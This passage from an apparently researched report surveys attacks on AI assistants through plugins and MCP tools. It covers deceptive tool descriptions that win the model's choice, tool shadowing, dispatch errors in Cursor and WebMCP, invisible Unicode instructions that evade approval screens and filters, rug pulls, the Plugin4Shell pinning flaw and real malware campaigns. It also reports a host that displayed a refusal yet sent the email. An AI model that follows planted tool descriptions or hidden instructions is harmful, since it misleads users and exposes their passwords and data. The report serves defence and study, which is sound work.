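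Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms require plugins to get permission to use data and system resources, host the plugins' code themselves so that they can review each update, and run plugins in isolation from one another. Hosting the code would help most against a precomputed password, because it would give reviewers access to the generator. *SECGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), by the same three researchers and two others, proposed an architecture based on isolation.

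## Tools that compete for requests under the Model Context Protocol

The tests in ChatGPT's plugin store showed that a request could go to the wrong plugin, but not how often. Researchers have since measured how often this happens with tools under MCP, and their experiments suggest two separate causes.

In a selection error, a tool's description persuades the model to choose the wrong tool. In a dispatch error, the model chooses correctly but the host runs a different tool. If a user has both a trusted password generator and a malicious one, either error can send the request to the malicious one. The user then gets a password that the attacker knows, and can't tell which error occurred without a log of what the model requested and what the host ran.

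### How names, descriptions and retrieval affect the choice

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to exploit the model's reliance on developers' descriptions. A tool can exaggerate its usefulness to get chosen more often, or copy a trusted tool's name and description so that the model confuses the two. They also tested deceptive names and descriptions for whole servers. One example adds "official" to PayPal's name. These attacks worked in 94% of trials on average across ten host-model pairings.

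Ordinary naming habits make imitation harder to notice. On npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". The packages came from different developers in about four-fifths of the groups, and a user can't tell from the names which package is the original.

The host's system prompt, which contains its own instructions to the model, can weaken a manipulative tool description. In a simple test host, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed such a description in all 15 trials, but in only one of 15 after they replaced the host's system prompt with Cursor's. However, the same attack succeeded in at least 93% of trials with the three other models they ran in Cursor, so a prompt that protects one model may give another little protection.

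Some hosts have too many tools to show the model at once. In a step called retrieval, they search the tool descriptions and give the model only the closest matches to the request. A shorter list can also help the model choose correctly. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, found that Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, picked the correct tool 81.7% of the time from a list of ten and 62.5% of the time from a list of 40, with no attacker involved.

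When a search selects which tools the model sees, a malicious tool's description has to match the request closely enough to be retrieved, and then lead the model to choose that tool over its rivals. An accurate description of a password generator should pass the search easily, because it shares its main words with the request. In their attack experiments, Dai and colleagues gave the model its tools directly, so their success rates don't account for the chance that a search would exclude the attacker's tool.

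### Claims that a tool is outdated or the best

The simplest way for a malicious tool to win a request is to make a claim about competing tools. In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit of MCP attacks and tested two such claims against four existing tools, running each attack ten times per tool. In one attack, the malicious tool's description stated that the original was deprecated, meaning that its developer no longer recommended it, and directed the model to the malicious tool. In the other, known as preference manipulation, the description claimed that the malicious tool was the best option.

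| Original tool | Successes when the description called it deprecated | Successes when the rival claimed to be best |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fetch | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Search_servers | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Use_tool | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All four | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

Guo and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the claim of deprecation worked over 80% of the time and the claim to be best over 70%. Both figures are correct as averages, but the claim to be best worked only half the time against Use_tool, the same rate as if the model had chosen at random between two tools.

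Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Eight successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, and the gap of six successes between the two attacks could be chance. The claim of deprecation could still plausibly work better, because it gives the model a reason to rule out the original tool, and the model cannot check whether the original still works.

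In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran related attacks on ten models. They offered malicious copies of real tools alongside the originals. Each copy had either a suffix added to its name or a boast at the start of its description. To count as successful, a copy also needed a second trick, such as returning a fake error message containing instructions or asking for information that the task didn't require.

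This makes the overall scores hard to interpret as selection rates. With OpenAI's GPT-5, boastful copies that relied on a fake error succeeded in 1.25% of trials, while boastful copies that asked for unnecessary information succeeded in 86.25%. GPT-5 could send that information only if it chose the malicious copy, so it must have done so in at least 86.25% of the second set of trials. It almost never obeyed a fake error even when no genuine tool was available, which probably explains the low score in the first set.

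A malicious password generator has done its damage once the user accepts the password, so the attack needs no further step. The risk therefore depends on the selection rate, which is how often a model chooses the malicious tool. A model with a high selection rate can still score well on a benchmark that counts an attack as successful only if the model also obeys a harmful instruction.

Models also differed widely. On the test where GPT-5 scored 86.25%, GPT-4o-mini scored 5%, apparently because it picked the genuine tool in most trials. When there was no genuine tool, it supplied the unnecessary information 95% of the time. Adding a suffix to the name was the weakest of the twelve attacks, at 14.6% on average, but Zhang and colleagues combined it only with the fake error, so the suffix may have attracted more calls than that figure suggests.

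### Descriptions that win without boasting

Boasts and commands in a tool's description are easy to spot, as Expedia's capital letters were in 2023. Dai and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could write an ordinary-sounding description that still gets the tool chosen. They assumed that the attacker could not see the target model, its instructions, its users' requests or the exact list of competing tools.

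The method is automated trial and error. One language model rewrites a genuine tool's description for the malicious tool to use. A second model, standing in for the target, can then call the malicious tool, the genuine one, another tool or none. The first model receives a record of which tool was called, if any, and a score for how natural the description sounds. It then tries again, with earlier successes and failures as examples. This took about four and a half minutes per tool on average, and the attacker has to do it only once.

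The researchers tuned the descriptions using Llama 3.3 as the stand-in, then tested them on four other models, GPT-5 and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, the newest of which was Qwen3.8. The requests came from two collections. TSABench covers 144 tools from real MCP servers, and MetaTool draws mainly on OpenAI's original plugins. The model usually had ten tools to choose from, including the genuine one and its malicious rival.

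They compared their method with four earlier attacks:

| Description of the malicious tool | Average success on the four new models | Highest detection rate on TSABench | Average rank given by people (1 = most suspicious, 6 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original, marked as important | 47.6% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Rewritten in an advertising style (GAPMA) | 39.3% | 0.1% | 3.90 |
| Tuned only to be chosen (AMA) | 64.7% | 2.1% | 3.81 |
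| Tuned, with an explicit command to choose it (ToolHijacker) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 2.68 |
| Tuned to be chosen and to sound natural (the new method) | 81.9% | 4.25% | 4.00 |
| Genuine tool's own description | n/a | n/a | 4.03 |

The attack in the first row adds only a marker of importance to an otherwise unaltered copy, and it was chosen 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if a model picked at random between two identical tools. The rate ranged from 29% to 77%, so the marker had some effect on some models. Still, an attacker who only copied a description could expect to get about half the requests, which makes half the baseline for judging the new method's 81.9%. Rewriting a description in an advertising style did slightly worse than that baseline.

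Attacks succeeded most often with GPT-5, which chose the malicious tool for 92.1% of TSABench requests, about as often as it had chosen the correct tool with no attacker present (91.1%). The success rate was about 75% for Qwen3.8, the most recent model in the study. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026, which may behave differently.

More genuine alternatives helped only a little. When three genuine tools could each handle the request, the malicious one was still chosen 75.9% of the time. An attacker who supplied three malicious tools raised the rate from 88.7% to 95.0%. The method also succeeded 80% to 83% of the time on tasks that needed several tools in sequence.

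Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on the descriptions. Three combine keyword rules with other checks, and two use a language model to judge the text. The keyword-based detectors flagged every description that carried the importance marker, and one of the language-model detectors caught most of those containing a command. None of the five flagged more than 4.25% of the new descriptions on TSABench, or 6.4% on MetaTool. The researchers also tried a sixth program, designed to find hidden instructions, but it flagged every benign description too, because tool descriptions are meant to tell a model when to act.

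Twenty people did no better when asked to rank sets of six descriptions by how suspicious they seemed. They ranked the new descriptions almost level with the genuine ones. The sample is too small to rule out a small difference, but a user glancing at an approval prompt would read less carefully than a paid participant looking for something wrong.

The researchers wrote tool descriptions but built no harmful tools. To test the attack realistically, they published a harmless version of their server and used it through Cline, one of the desktop hosts that Li and Gao examined. The model chose their tool every time. The attack still depends on someone installing the tool.

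### Changing how a trusted tool is used

A tool's description can also affect a request even if the model doesn't select that tool, as AMZPRO's did when it changed the language of ChatGPT's reply. A description that changes how the model uses another tool is one form of tool shadowing, a term that also covers imitating a trusted tool.

Li and Gao tested whether one tool's description could change how a model used another tool. They used an email tool and an unrelated tool for adding numbers, whose description gave false information about where emails should go. When the user asked to send an email, the model chose the correct email tool but filled in the attacker's address, even though the adding tool never ran. The attack worked in most pairings of Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with three models. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but in some cases it displayed a refusal and sent the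 email anyway. Three of the four hosts hid the details by default, so their users saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent.

Guo and colleagues recorded similar success, in eight of ten runs against one tool and seven of ten against another. For passwords, such a description might lead the model to ask an uncompromised generator for a short password, or one drawn from a small set of characters. Checking which tool ran would not reveal this, because the model would have called the intended tool.

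### When the host runs a different tool

The clearest case of a dispatch error is in Cursor. Li and Gao set up two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`, then compared OpenAI's log of the model's reply with what Cursor did next. The model picked one server's tool, but Cursor ran the other server's.

Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name before sending the list to the model, so the model's reply specified which of the two `send_email` tools to run. But when Cursor carried out the call, it ignored the server's name and ran whichever `send_email` came first in its list, which followed the order of the user's configuration file. The other three hosts did not have this problem.

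An attacker can exploit this only if the malicious server comes before the trusted one in the file. Users who add each new server at the end get some accidental protection, because the older server takes priority. But a malicious password generator that was already installed would receive every call meant for a trusted generator of the same name added later. Calls can also go to the wrong server without an attacker. Li and Gao found five published servers whose descriptions contained instructions for the model to call another tool by name, which could cause this error if two tools shared that name.

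Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. Li and Gao report no fix, and it is unclear whether current versions still do this.

A related problem affects WebMCP, a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent. The list of tools can change while the page is open. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, checking out of an online shop and updating a graphics driver.

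In one attack, the script removed a genuine tool and registered a malicious one under the same name, which succeeded in 94% of runs. In another, it registered the name before the genuine tool could, and the first tool to register kept the name. This succeeded in 100% of runs. In both attacks, the model called the right tool name, but the attacker's code ran. As with Cursor, the order in which tools appeared decided which one ran.

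The researchers then varied the moment at which the script replaced the tool:

| Moment of replacement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the agent started work | 100% |
| After the agent fetched the tool list, before the model's first decision | 0% |
| After the model chose a tool, before the first call went out | 0% |
| After the first call | 0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that replacement has to happen before the first legitimate call. In their tests, the attack also failed at two moments before that call, so the window may be even narrower. In the main experiment, however, the replacement waited for a trigger during the task and still usually worked, though the researchers note that the two set-ups were not equivalent. They also used a software substitute for the browser's own WebMCP feature, so the timing could differ in a real browser.

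Even the narrow window barely hinders an attacker whose script runs as the page loads, before the agent begins. The attacks in the experiment were noticeable because the agent finished the user's task in only 17% to 18% of runs. The malicious tools disrupted the first step, but a malicious password generator would have no reason to do so, and the user would receive a usable password.

### A tool against the model's own answer

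All the selection experiments so far set one tool against another. When a user asks for a password, the competition may be between a tool and the model itself. The share of requests that a malicious generator captures is then the product of two rates:

share captured = (how often the model calls any generator) × (how often it picks the malicious one when it does)

If a model called a password generator for half of all password requests and picked the malicious one in 80% of those calls, the attacker would get 40% of the requests. The benchmarks measure how often the model picks the malicious tool, using tasks that lead it to call a tool nearly every time. Dai and colleagues wrote requests for TSABench that the model could fulfil only by using a particular tool, and every task in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues needs at least one tool. Dai's team told the model to reply directly if it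 needed no tool, but gave it no requests of that kind.

If the user has installed only one password generator, the model will choose it in close to 100% of the cases where it calls a generator, even without any persuasion. Whether a request reaches that generator then depends on whether the model calls a tool at all.

The WebMCP study comes closest to measuring this. In some runs, Lee and colleagues added a tool that the task didn't need. When the tool had a neutral name and a plain description, none of the three models called it. When its description presented it as a required step, they called it in 59% of runs on average, with GPT-5.4 at 78%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%. Most of these runs still completed the user's task, so the extra call would have been easy to miss.

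An unneeded tool with a plausible business name was called in 39% of runs. Labelling a tool as read-only had inconsistent effects. A tool with only the label was called in 6% of runs in one test, while a tool that also had a name suggesting an official audit was called in 87% of runs in another.

These results apply only loosely to passwords. The unneeded tools were irrelevant to the user's request, so a model had no reason to call them unless the description gave a false one, which is how the 59% rate arose. A password generator needs no such deception when a user asks for a password, so the rate of zero for a plainly described tool is little reassurance.

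None of these experiments measures how often a model passes a password request to a tool when the model could have answered it itself. MetaTool's subtitle is "Deciding whether to use tools and which to use", but Dai and colleagues used it only to test which tool a model chooses. A suitable test would repeat the same password request with no generator installed, with a plainly described generator, and with a persuasively described one, and count the tool calls in each case.

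A high count could reflect sensible tool use rather than a mistake by the model. A legitimate generator that uses proper randomness is a better source of passwords than a language model, so a well-trained model might call one whenever it is available. Training models to use tools better could then send more password requests to plugins, including malicious ones.

Results from tests of competing tools apply directly when the host lists a trusted password generator as just another tool. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the model usually chose a malicious tool even when it competed with three genuine ones. The host would need to give a trusted generator priority that doesn't depend on how the model compares tool descriptions.

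### Which fixes suit which failure

A dispatch error needs a fix in the host or the protocol, because the model has already chosen the right tool. Lee and colleagues recommend that the host give each tool a permanent internal identifier, tied to the tool's source, when the tool is first registered. The model's choice would refer to that identifier, and before each call the host would check that the tool's owner and definition had not changed. Cursor already had most of the information it needed, since the model's reply included the server's name.

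The researchers tested a simple version of the rule that rejected any tool using an existing name from a different source. The attack success rate fell to zero for both kinds of replacement, although they simulated the rule in the agent's software instead of building it into a browser. Rejecting whichever tool arrives second would not be enough, because an attacker who registered first would keep the name. The host must also be able to determine which source is entitled to the name.

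MCP makes it harder to establish who developed a tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, points out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. Hosts trust a server because of its web address or its location on the user's computer. The catalogue recommends signed tool definitions and mutual authentication, in which the host and the server each prove who they are. With these, a host could reliably connect a tool's name to the developer the user meant to trust.

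Verifying who developed a tool does little to protect against the model selecting the wrong one. If the model selects a malicious developer's tool, the host will confirm that the tool comes from that developer and then run it. Identity checks help only if the host also restricts which developers' tools may handle passwords.

Better models might reduce selection errors, but they can't be expected to fix dispatch errors. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their successors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that replaced a tool succeeded every time against all four models. The success rate of attacks that used persuasive descriptions fell from 75% to 38% with the newer Claude model but rose from 72% to 78% with the newer OpenAI model.

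To counter manipulated descriptions, Shen and colleagues recommend that hosts require unique names, strip out commands and filter text that could bias the choice of tool. That should stop the cruder attacks, but Dai's results show that a description can get its tool chosen without containing any obvious command or boast to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained to recognise risky tool use. It cut the average success rate across all their attacks from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.

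Lee and colleagues had more success when they assumed the model would sometimes choose a malicious tool and restricted the information that third-party tools could receive. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. Like any limit on what a plugin receives, this protects the user's data but does little to stop the plugin from returning a password the attacker can predict.

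Approval prompts and pinned definitions (which lock a tool's description after the user accepts it) leave a similar gap, because a description can be persuasive to the model from the start and still look harmless to the person approving it. A more direct remedy is to keep descriptions from influencing which tool handles a sensitive request. A host could let the user choose a password generator once and send every password generation request to it, or have the model plan the task before it reads any plugin's description.

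## Malicious add-ons found in use and the checks meant to stop them

The experiments on competing tools assumed that the user had already installed the attacker's plugin. Attackers have gotten users to do this many times. In the cases security firms have documented, the attackers mostly took emails, files or saved passwords directly, without trying to influence which tool the model chose.

### Fake crypto-exchange servers

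On 26 November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. They posed as tools for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways, and offered to check a wallet's points and eligibility. To use one, a user had to copy it from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a test in which Apiiro ran a server on an isolated Windows machine. When the agent started the server, a hidden background task began immediately and fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. The malware was running before the agent made its first tool call.

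The server installed two pieces of malware. One, a stealer called Beretta, took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and data from the password manager KeePass, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the other replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers.

Like a rigged password, the swapped address is a random-looking string that an attacker chose and the user has little reason to check. But the malware changed addresses copied from any program, so the assistant contributed to the theft only by starting the server.

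Apiiro found that the 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, but it published no count of victims. Some of that money may not have come through the MCP servers. When Apiiro reported the operation, 34 of its 36 live repositories (online folders of code) were trading bots, wallet tools and similar lures.

The operators also made the repositories look popular, which could mislead users who chose a server by its popularity. In 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried, one of their repositories came first. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch created for the purpose.

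### Working copies of popular skills

On the same day, another firm, AIR Security, reported a campaign against users of coding agents such as Claude Code. Since July, attackers had published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each copy included a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++ alongside a malicious library. The updater loaded the library, which installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan steals passwords on Windows, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

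*TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fake skills also worked as advertised. A developer who tried one would have seen it work. Some copies ran the malware during installation, before the agent had any request to route.

AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November, but 413 were forks, copies that any GitHub user can make with a click. The attackers had used a stolen access token to alter another 20, which belonged to real developers. The total shows how far the files had spread but is weak evidence of how many computers they infected.

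### The email tool that copied every message

The best-documented case of malicious code running through ordinary tool calls is postmark-mcp, an npm package published in September 2025. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, the security firm that exposed it, found that version 1.0.16 contained one added line, which blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include invoices, internal memos and password resets.

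Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. Koi found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's official repository, added the line and published the result under the same name. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version number and the method.

The user wanted to send an email, and the model correctly routed the request to the email tool the user had installed. The mistake came earlier, when the user installed an impostor. The tool sent the email as asked but added a recipient, so the attacker got a copy of the message without replacing any result.

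ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that the package went online on 15 September and turned malicious on 17 September, about two days later. These dates suggest a much shorter clean period than Koi implies by presenting the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust, with 15 clean versions that became part of developers' daily work.

The scale is also uncertain. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but only the download figure was measured. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at 1,643, and download counts usually include repeat installations and automated copies.

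### Browser extensions that read the chat

An attacker can also collect conversations without being connected to the assistant. In December 2025, Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with about six million Chrome users, was harvesting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. A July 2025 update had added scripts that ran on the assistants' web pages and copied prompts and replies as they passed through the browser. The collection continued even when the VPN was off.

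The extension captured every request made in that browser, including any for a password, along with the reply. It had no tool description, and the model never chose it. A password from a legitimate generator would be exposed as soon as it appeared in the chat. Koi did not report that the extension changed any replies, though an extension that can alter a web page could do so.

### How attackers get an add-on installed

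Other campaigns have used the same methods. In one, attackers created a network of fake accounts around a copied MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring and submitted the server to MCP registries, where, Straiker found, it appeared beside genuine contributions. OpenSourceMalware found 386 malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry for the ClawdBot agent. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code to the copies after people had begun to install them.

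*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites one study that found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills it examined, and another that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about one in 640. Neither figure establishes how common malicious add-ons are. The first includes careless faults such as exposed secrets, and the second counts only confirmed cases, so it could miss well-hidden ones.

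Sometimes the assistant helps to choose the add-on. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories disguised as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT surfaced malicious repositories without anyone giving them a link. This resembles topic squatting at an earlier stage, because the attacker describes a repository so that an agent looking for a new capability will find it. A user who accepts the agent's suggestion installs the plugin.

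Summaries can make researchers' demonstrations look like attacks. In *Plugin4Shell*, AIR Security says it seized control of more than 26,000 agents with a malicious skill that it had built and spread itself. The company also refers to 925 skills "hijacked" through the repositories behind them. It does not say in its summary who hijacked them, so the number is weak evidence of criminal activity.

### What the attackers took

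The four cases above with the clearest accounts compare as follows:

| Case | What attackers captured | Did the model's routing matter? | Did they replace a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Lighter and Aster servers | Browser data, wallets, password-manager data | No, the malware ran at launch | Yes, copied wallet addresses, outside the assistant |
| Fake coding skills | Passwords and other data on the computer | No for copies that ran at installation | None reported |
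| postmark-mcp | Every email sent through the tool | Yes, but the model called the tool the user wanted | No, the tool added a hidden recipient |
| Urban VPN Proxy | Prompts and replies | No | None reported |

None of these reports describes a plugin that answered a password request with a password the plugin's author knew. The iotaseed.io theft is still the closest match, but it involved a website, not an AI assistant.

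One explanation is that attackers have better options. Password-stealing malware can take every password saved in a browser within minutes, whereas a rigged generator captures one at a time, and only when a user requests a new password. An attacker whose code already runs on the victim's computer has little reason to wait for those requests.

But a rigged password generator would also be harder to find. Investigators caught the other malicious add-ons through a suspicious line of code, a strange file or a connection to an unfamiliar server. A remote generator that records its passwords leaves nothing on the user's computer, and one that precomputes them needs no unusual connection. Victims would see only a login with the correct password, which could have many causes. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that the attack is rare.

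### Store rules and security scans

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT apps are stricter than its 2023 rules. They ban manipulative descriptions, require developers to collect only the data a tool needs, and forbid apps from collecting credentials such as passwords and API keys. A reviewer can compare the fields in a schema with the tool's stated purpose and question any that seem unnecessary.

These rules are most useful against a plugin that requests more data than it needs. An email tool like postmark-mcp needs the whole message to send it, so its schema would have looked reasonable. A password generator might request only a length. If it runs on the developer's server and stores the passwords it generates, it breaks the rule against collecting passwords, but a reviewer who sees only the schema and the replies can't see that it does.

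Automated scans have missed cruder attacks. One of the fake coding skills was still listed on the skills.sh registry as having passed three independent security audits. Urban VPN Proxy carried a "Featured" badge in Google's extension store. The fake exchange servers bypassed registry scanners because users copied them straight from GitHub.

Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour had changed between versions. This approach suits plugins that turn malicious after a clean start, but if a plugin is malicious from its first version, there is no clean version to compare it with.

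### Approval prompts

Requiring users to approve each tool call would not have stopped the fake exchange servers, which did their damage before any call, and would have helped little against postmark-mcp. The model's call contained an ordinary email with the intended recipient, and the package's own code added the hidden copy afterwards, so even a user who read every argument would have approved the call.

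Users often make their only real decision about a plugin when they install it. Red Hat (2026) points out that a Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, commands, scripts and MCP servers, which can call one another. The user agrees to the installation without being asked about each part. None of the parts run in a sandbox (a confined space with restricted access), so they all have the user's full permissions.

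Even when asked to approve a tool, the user may not see the same text as the model. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, studied a set of characters in Unicode, the standard for computer text, that common applications don't display. A developer can write part of a tool description in these characters, so that the approval screen appears to contain only the harmless part while the model receives all of it.

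Rashidi built an MCP server and client and tried eight ways of planting instructions, in places such as a tool's description, name, schema and error messages. For each, Rashidi recorded whether the text reached the model's context, got past a filter that looked for suspicious phrases, and was hidden on the approval screen. Rashidi also recorded whether the user had to approve a tool again after it changed.

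| Outcome | Number of the eight techniques |
|---|---|
| Reached the model's context | 8 |
| Got past the filter | 4 |
| Invisible on the approval screen | 1 |
| Forced a new approval after a change | 0 |

Only the invisible characters got past both the filter and the human reviewer. The other seven techniques left something on screen that a careful user could have noticed. The filter flagged none of 25 ordinary descriptions. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries.

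The test measured whether the hidden text was delivered to the model, but did not establish how often a model would obey it. It also used a representative approval screen instead of surveying the products people use. The weakness has a simple remedy, which Rashidi calls a byte-faithful view. The screen should account for every character that the model will receive. A host could display invisible characters as visible codes, or reject descriptions that contain them.

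The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix with a better screen. MCP lets a server notify the host that its tools have changed, which prompts the host to fetch the new list, but the protocol does not require the host to ask the user for approval again. A developer can therefore get approval for one tool description and then replace it with another, which is known as a rug pull.

### Pinning a reviewed version

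Pinning is the usual defense against a rug pull. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character string calculated from that snapshot of the code. The host should then install only that snapshot, even if the developer publishes a newer version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the added line.

In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw, which it called Plugin4Shell, in how four coding agents implemented pinning. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

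The problem arose from Git, which stores the code and its history. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git lets a repository's owner give a branch (a separate line of development) almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash, the identifier of a snapshot of the code. If a branch and a snapshot match the same string, Git can use the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the pinned hash lead to different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the problem, where it fetched the correct snapshot but could then switch to another.

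The attacker had to control the repository, either by owning it or by taking it over. The user did not have to do anything. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless installed plugin.

The fix takes one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent calculates which snapshot it has and stops if it doesn't match the pin. A marketplace can't make this check because the substitution happens on the user's machine after the marketplace's review. It could accept only plugins from code-hosting sites that forbid hash-like branch names, but AIR says this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and wouldn't help with Gemini CLI.

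Trent writes that AIR built working exploits in May and reported the flaw in June. According to Constantin, Claude Code has included a fix since version 2.1.179, and Codex since 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the patches from Anthropic and OpenAI support its main finding.

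Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins that users install without a pinned version or hash. Each installation fetches the developer's latest published version, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

Correctly pinning versions would not have stopped the fake exchange servers or the fake coding skills, because they were already malicious when users first installed them. It also would not protect users from a password generator whose author built in a secret key from the start, unless a reviewer found the key before approving that version.

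Pinning also requires access to the code. When a plugin runs on its developer's server, the host can lock the tool's description and schema but cannot detect changes to the program behind them. A remote password generator could work safely during a review and start recording the passwords it produces the next day, without changing its description.

Shen and colleagues recommend signing tool definitions, which would reveal a change to a tool's description but not to the program behind it. Rashidi discusses one such proposal, ETDI, which uses the login standard OAuth to guard against impostor tools and rug pulls. He notes that a properly registered tool could still hide text in its description. A signature on an impostor's package could have revealed that it didn't come from Postmark, if the host knew which signature to expect.

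### Hooks that receive every prompt

The lifecycle hooks mentioned earlier let plugins in some coding agents receive requests without competing for them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a `UserPromptSubmit` hook, which runs whenever the user submits a prompt, before the model processes it. The hook receives the full text of the prompt and can block it or add text for the model to read. A plugin can include such a hook.

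Hooks have legitimate uses. A company might use one to stop employees from pasting secrets into a prompt, or to add a project's coding rules. To do either, the hook has to receive the prompt before the model does.

This removes most of the uncertainty in interception for a malicious plugin. The host sends the plugin every request, so it doesn't need a persuasive tool description. It could detect a request that mentions a password and add text directing the model to the plugin's own generator. Limits on the fields in a tool's schema would not apply, because the prompt reaches the hook by a different path.

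Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages, has added session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings so that it runs again whenever a session begins. The hook can remain after the user removes the infected package because it is stored in the agent's own configuration. Attackers therefore know about hooks, but Trent describes no case in which they used a prompt hook to replace an answer.

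A host could reduce the risk by asking the user for separate permission before giving a plugin access to every prompt, much as a phone asks before an app uses the microphone. Installing a word counter would then no longer automatically allow it to read everything the user types.

### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of MCP released its largest revision since launch. Kale, who builds systems that use the protocol, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves much of the responsibility for security from the protocol to the people who run hosts and servers.

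Previously, a host and a server opened a session with a handshake, and later messages belonged to that session. Now each request carries the protocol version and the host's details, and any copy of the server can answer it. This makes large services easier to run, but a security check at the start of a connection is no longer enough, and a company's gateway has to inspect every call.

Servers that need to remember something between calls now pass a handle, a string that identifies the saved information. Kale warns that because the handle appears in the conversation, someone who can read it there, or plant a different one, may be able to use it as a credential. Servers should therefore check on each request that the handle belongs to the user presenting it.

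Another change, the MCP Apps extension, lets a server supply an interactive panel that the host displays in a sandboxed frame. The panel could make a plugin's involvement more obvious than a reply in the model's words would, but a malicious server could also use it to ask for information. The revision also adopts standard OAuth logins, with access tokens that should work only for the server they were issued to. This makes a stolen token harder to reuse elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent a server from returning deceptive answers.

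None of the changes Kale lists requires a host to ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. Rashidi tested the earlier protocol, which had an opening handshake, but the host still receives tool descriptions from the server and decides how to display them.

To decide who should fix such problems, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, assign each known attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest and name a second part as a fallback. They found that most existing defences concentrate on the tools themselves, with persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain through which users obtain plugins.

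Plugin4Shell and the misleading approval screen are both within the host's control, because the host installs the code and draws the screen. The fake exchange servers came through the supply chain, and no marketplace could intervene once a user had copied one from GitHub. After that, the host could intervene only when it started the server, by restricting which files and network addresses the server could reach.

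## IsolateGPT, which runs each plugin in isolation

A plugin with restricted access to files and the network can still read and influence a great deal inside the assistant. IsolateGPT is a research design by Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) for reducing that influence. It gives each plugin a separate model and memory, and sends everything that passes between plugins through one trusted program. They released the design as SecGPT in March 2024 and presented it as IsolateGPT in February 2025.

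Execution isolation, the principle behind IsolateGPT, is older than AI assistants. Programs run in separate compartments and can affect one another only through channels the system controls. Chrome runs websites in separate processes, and phones isolate apps in a similar way.

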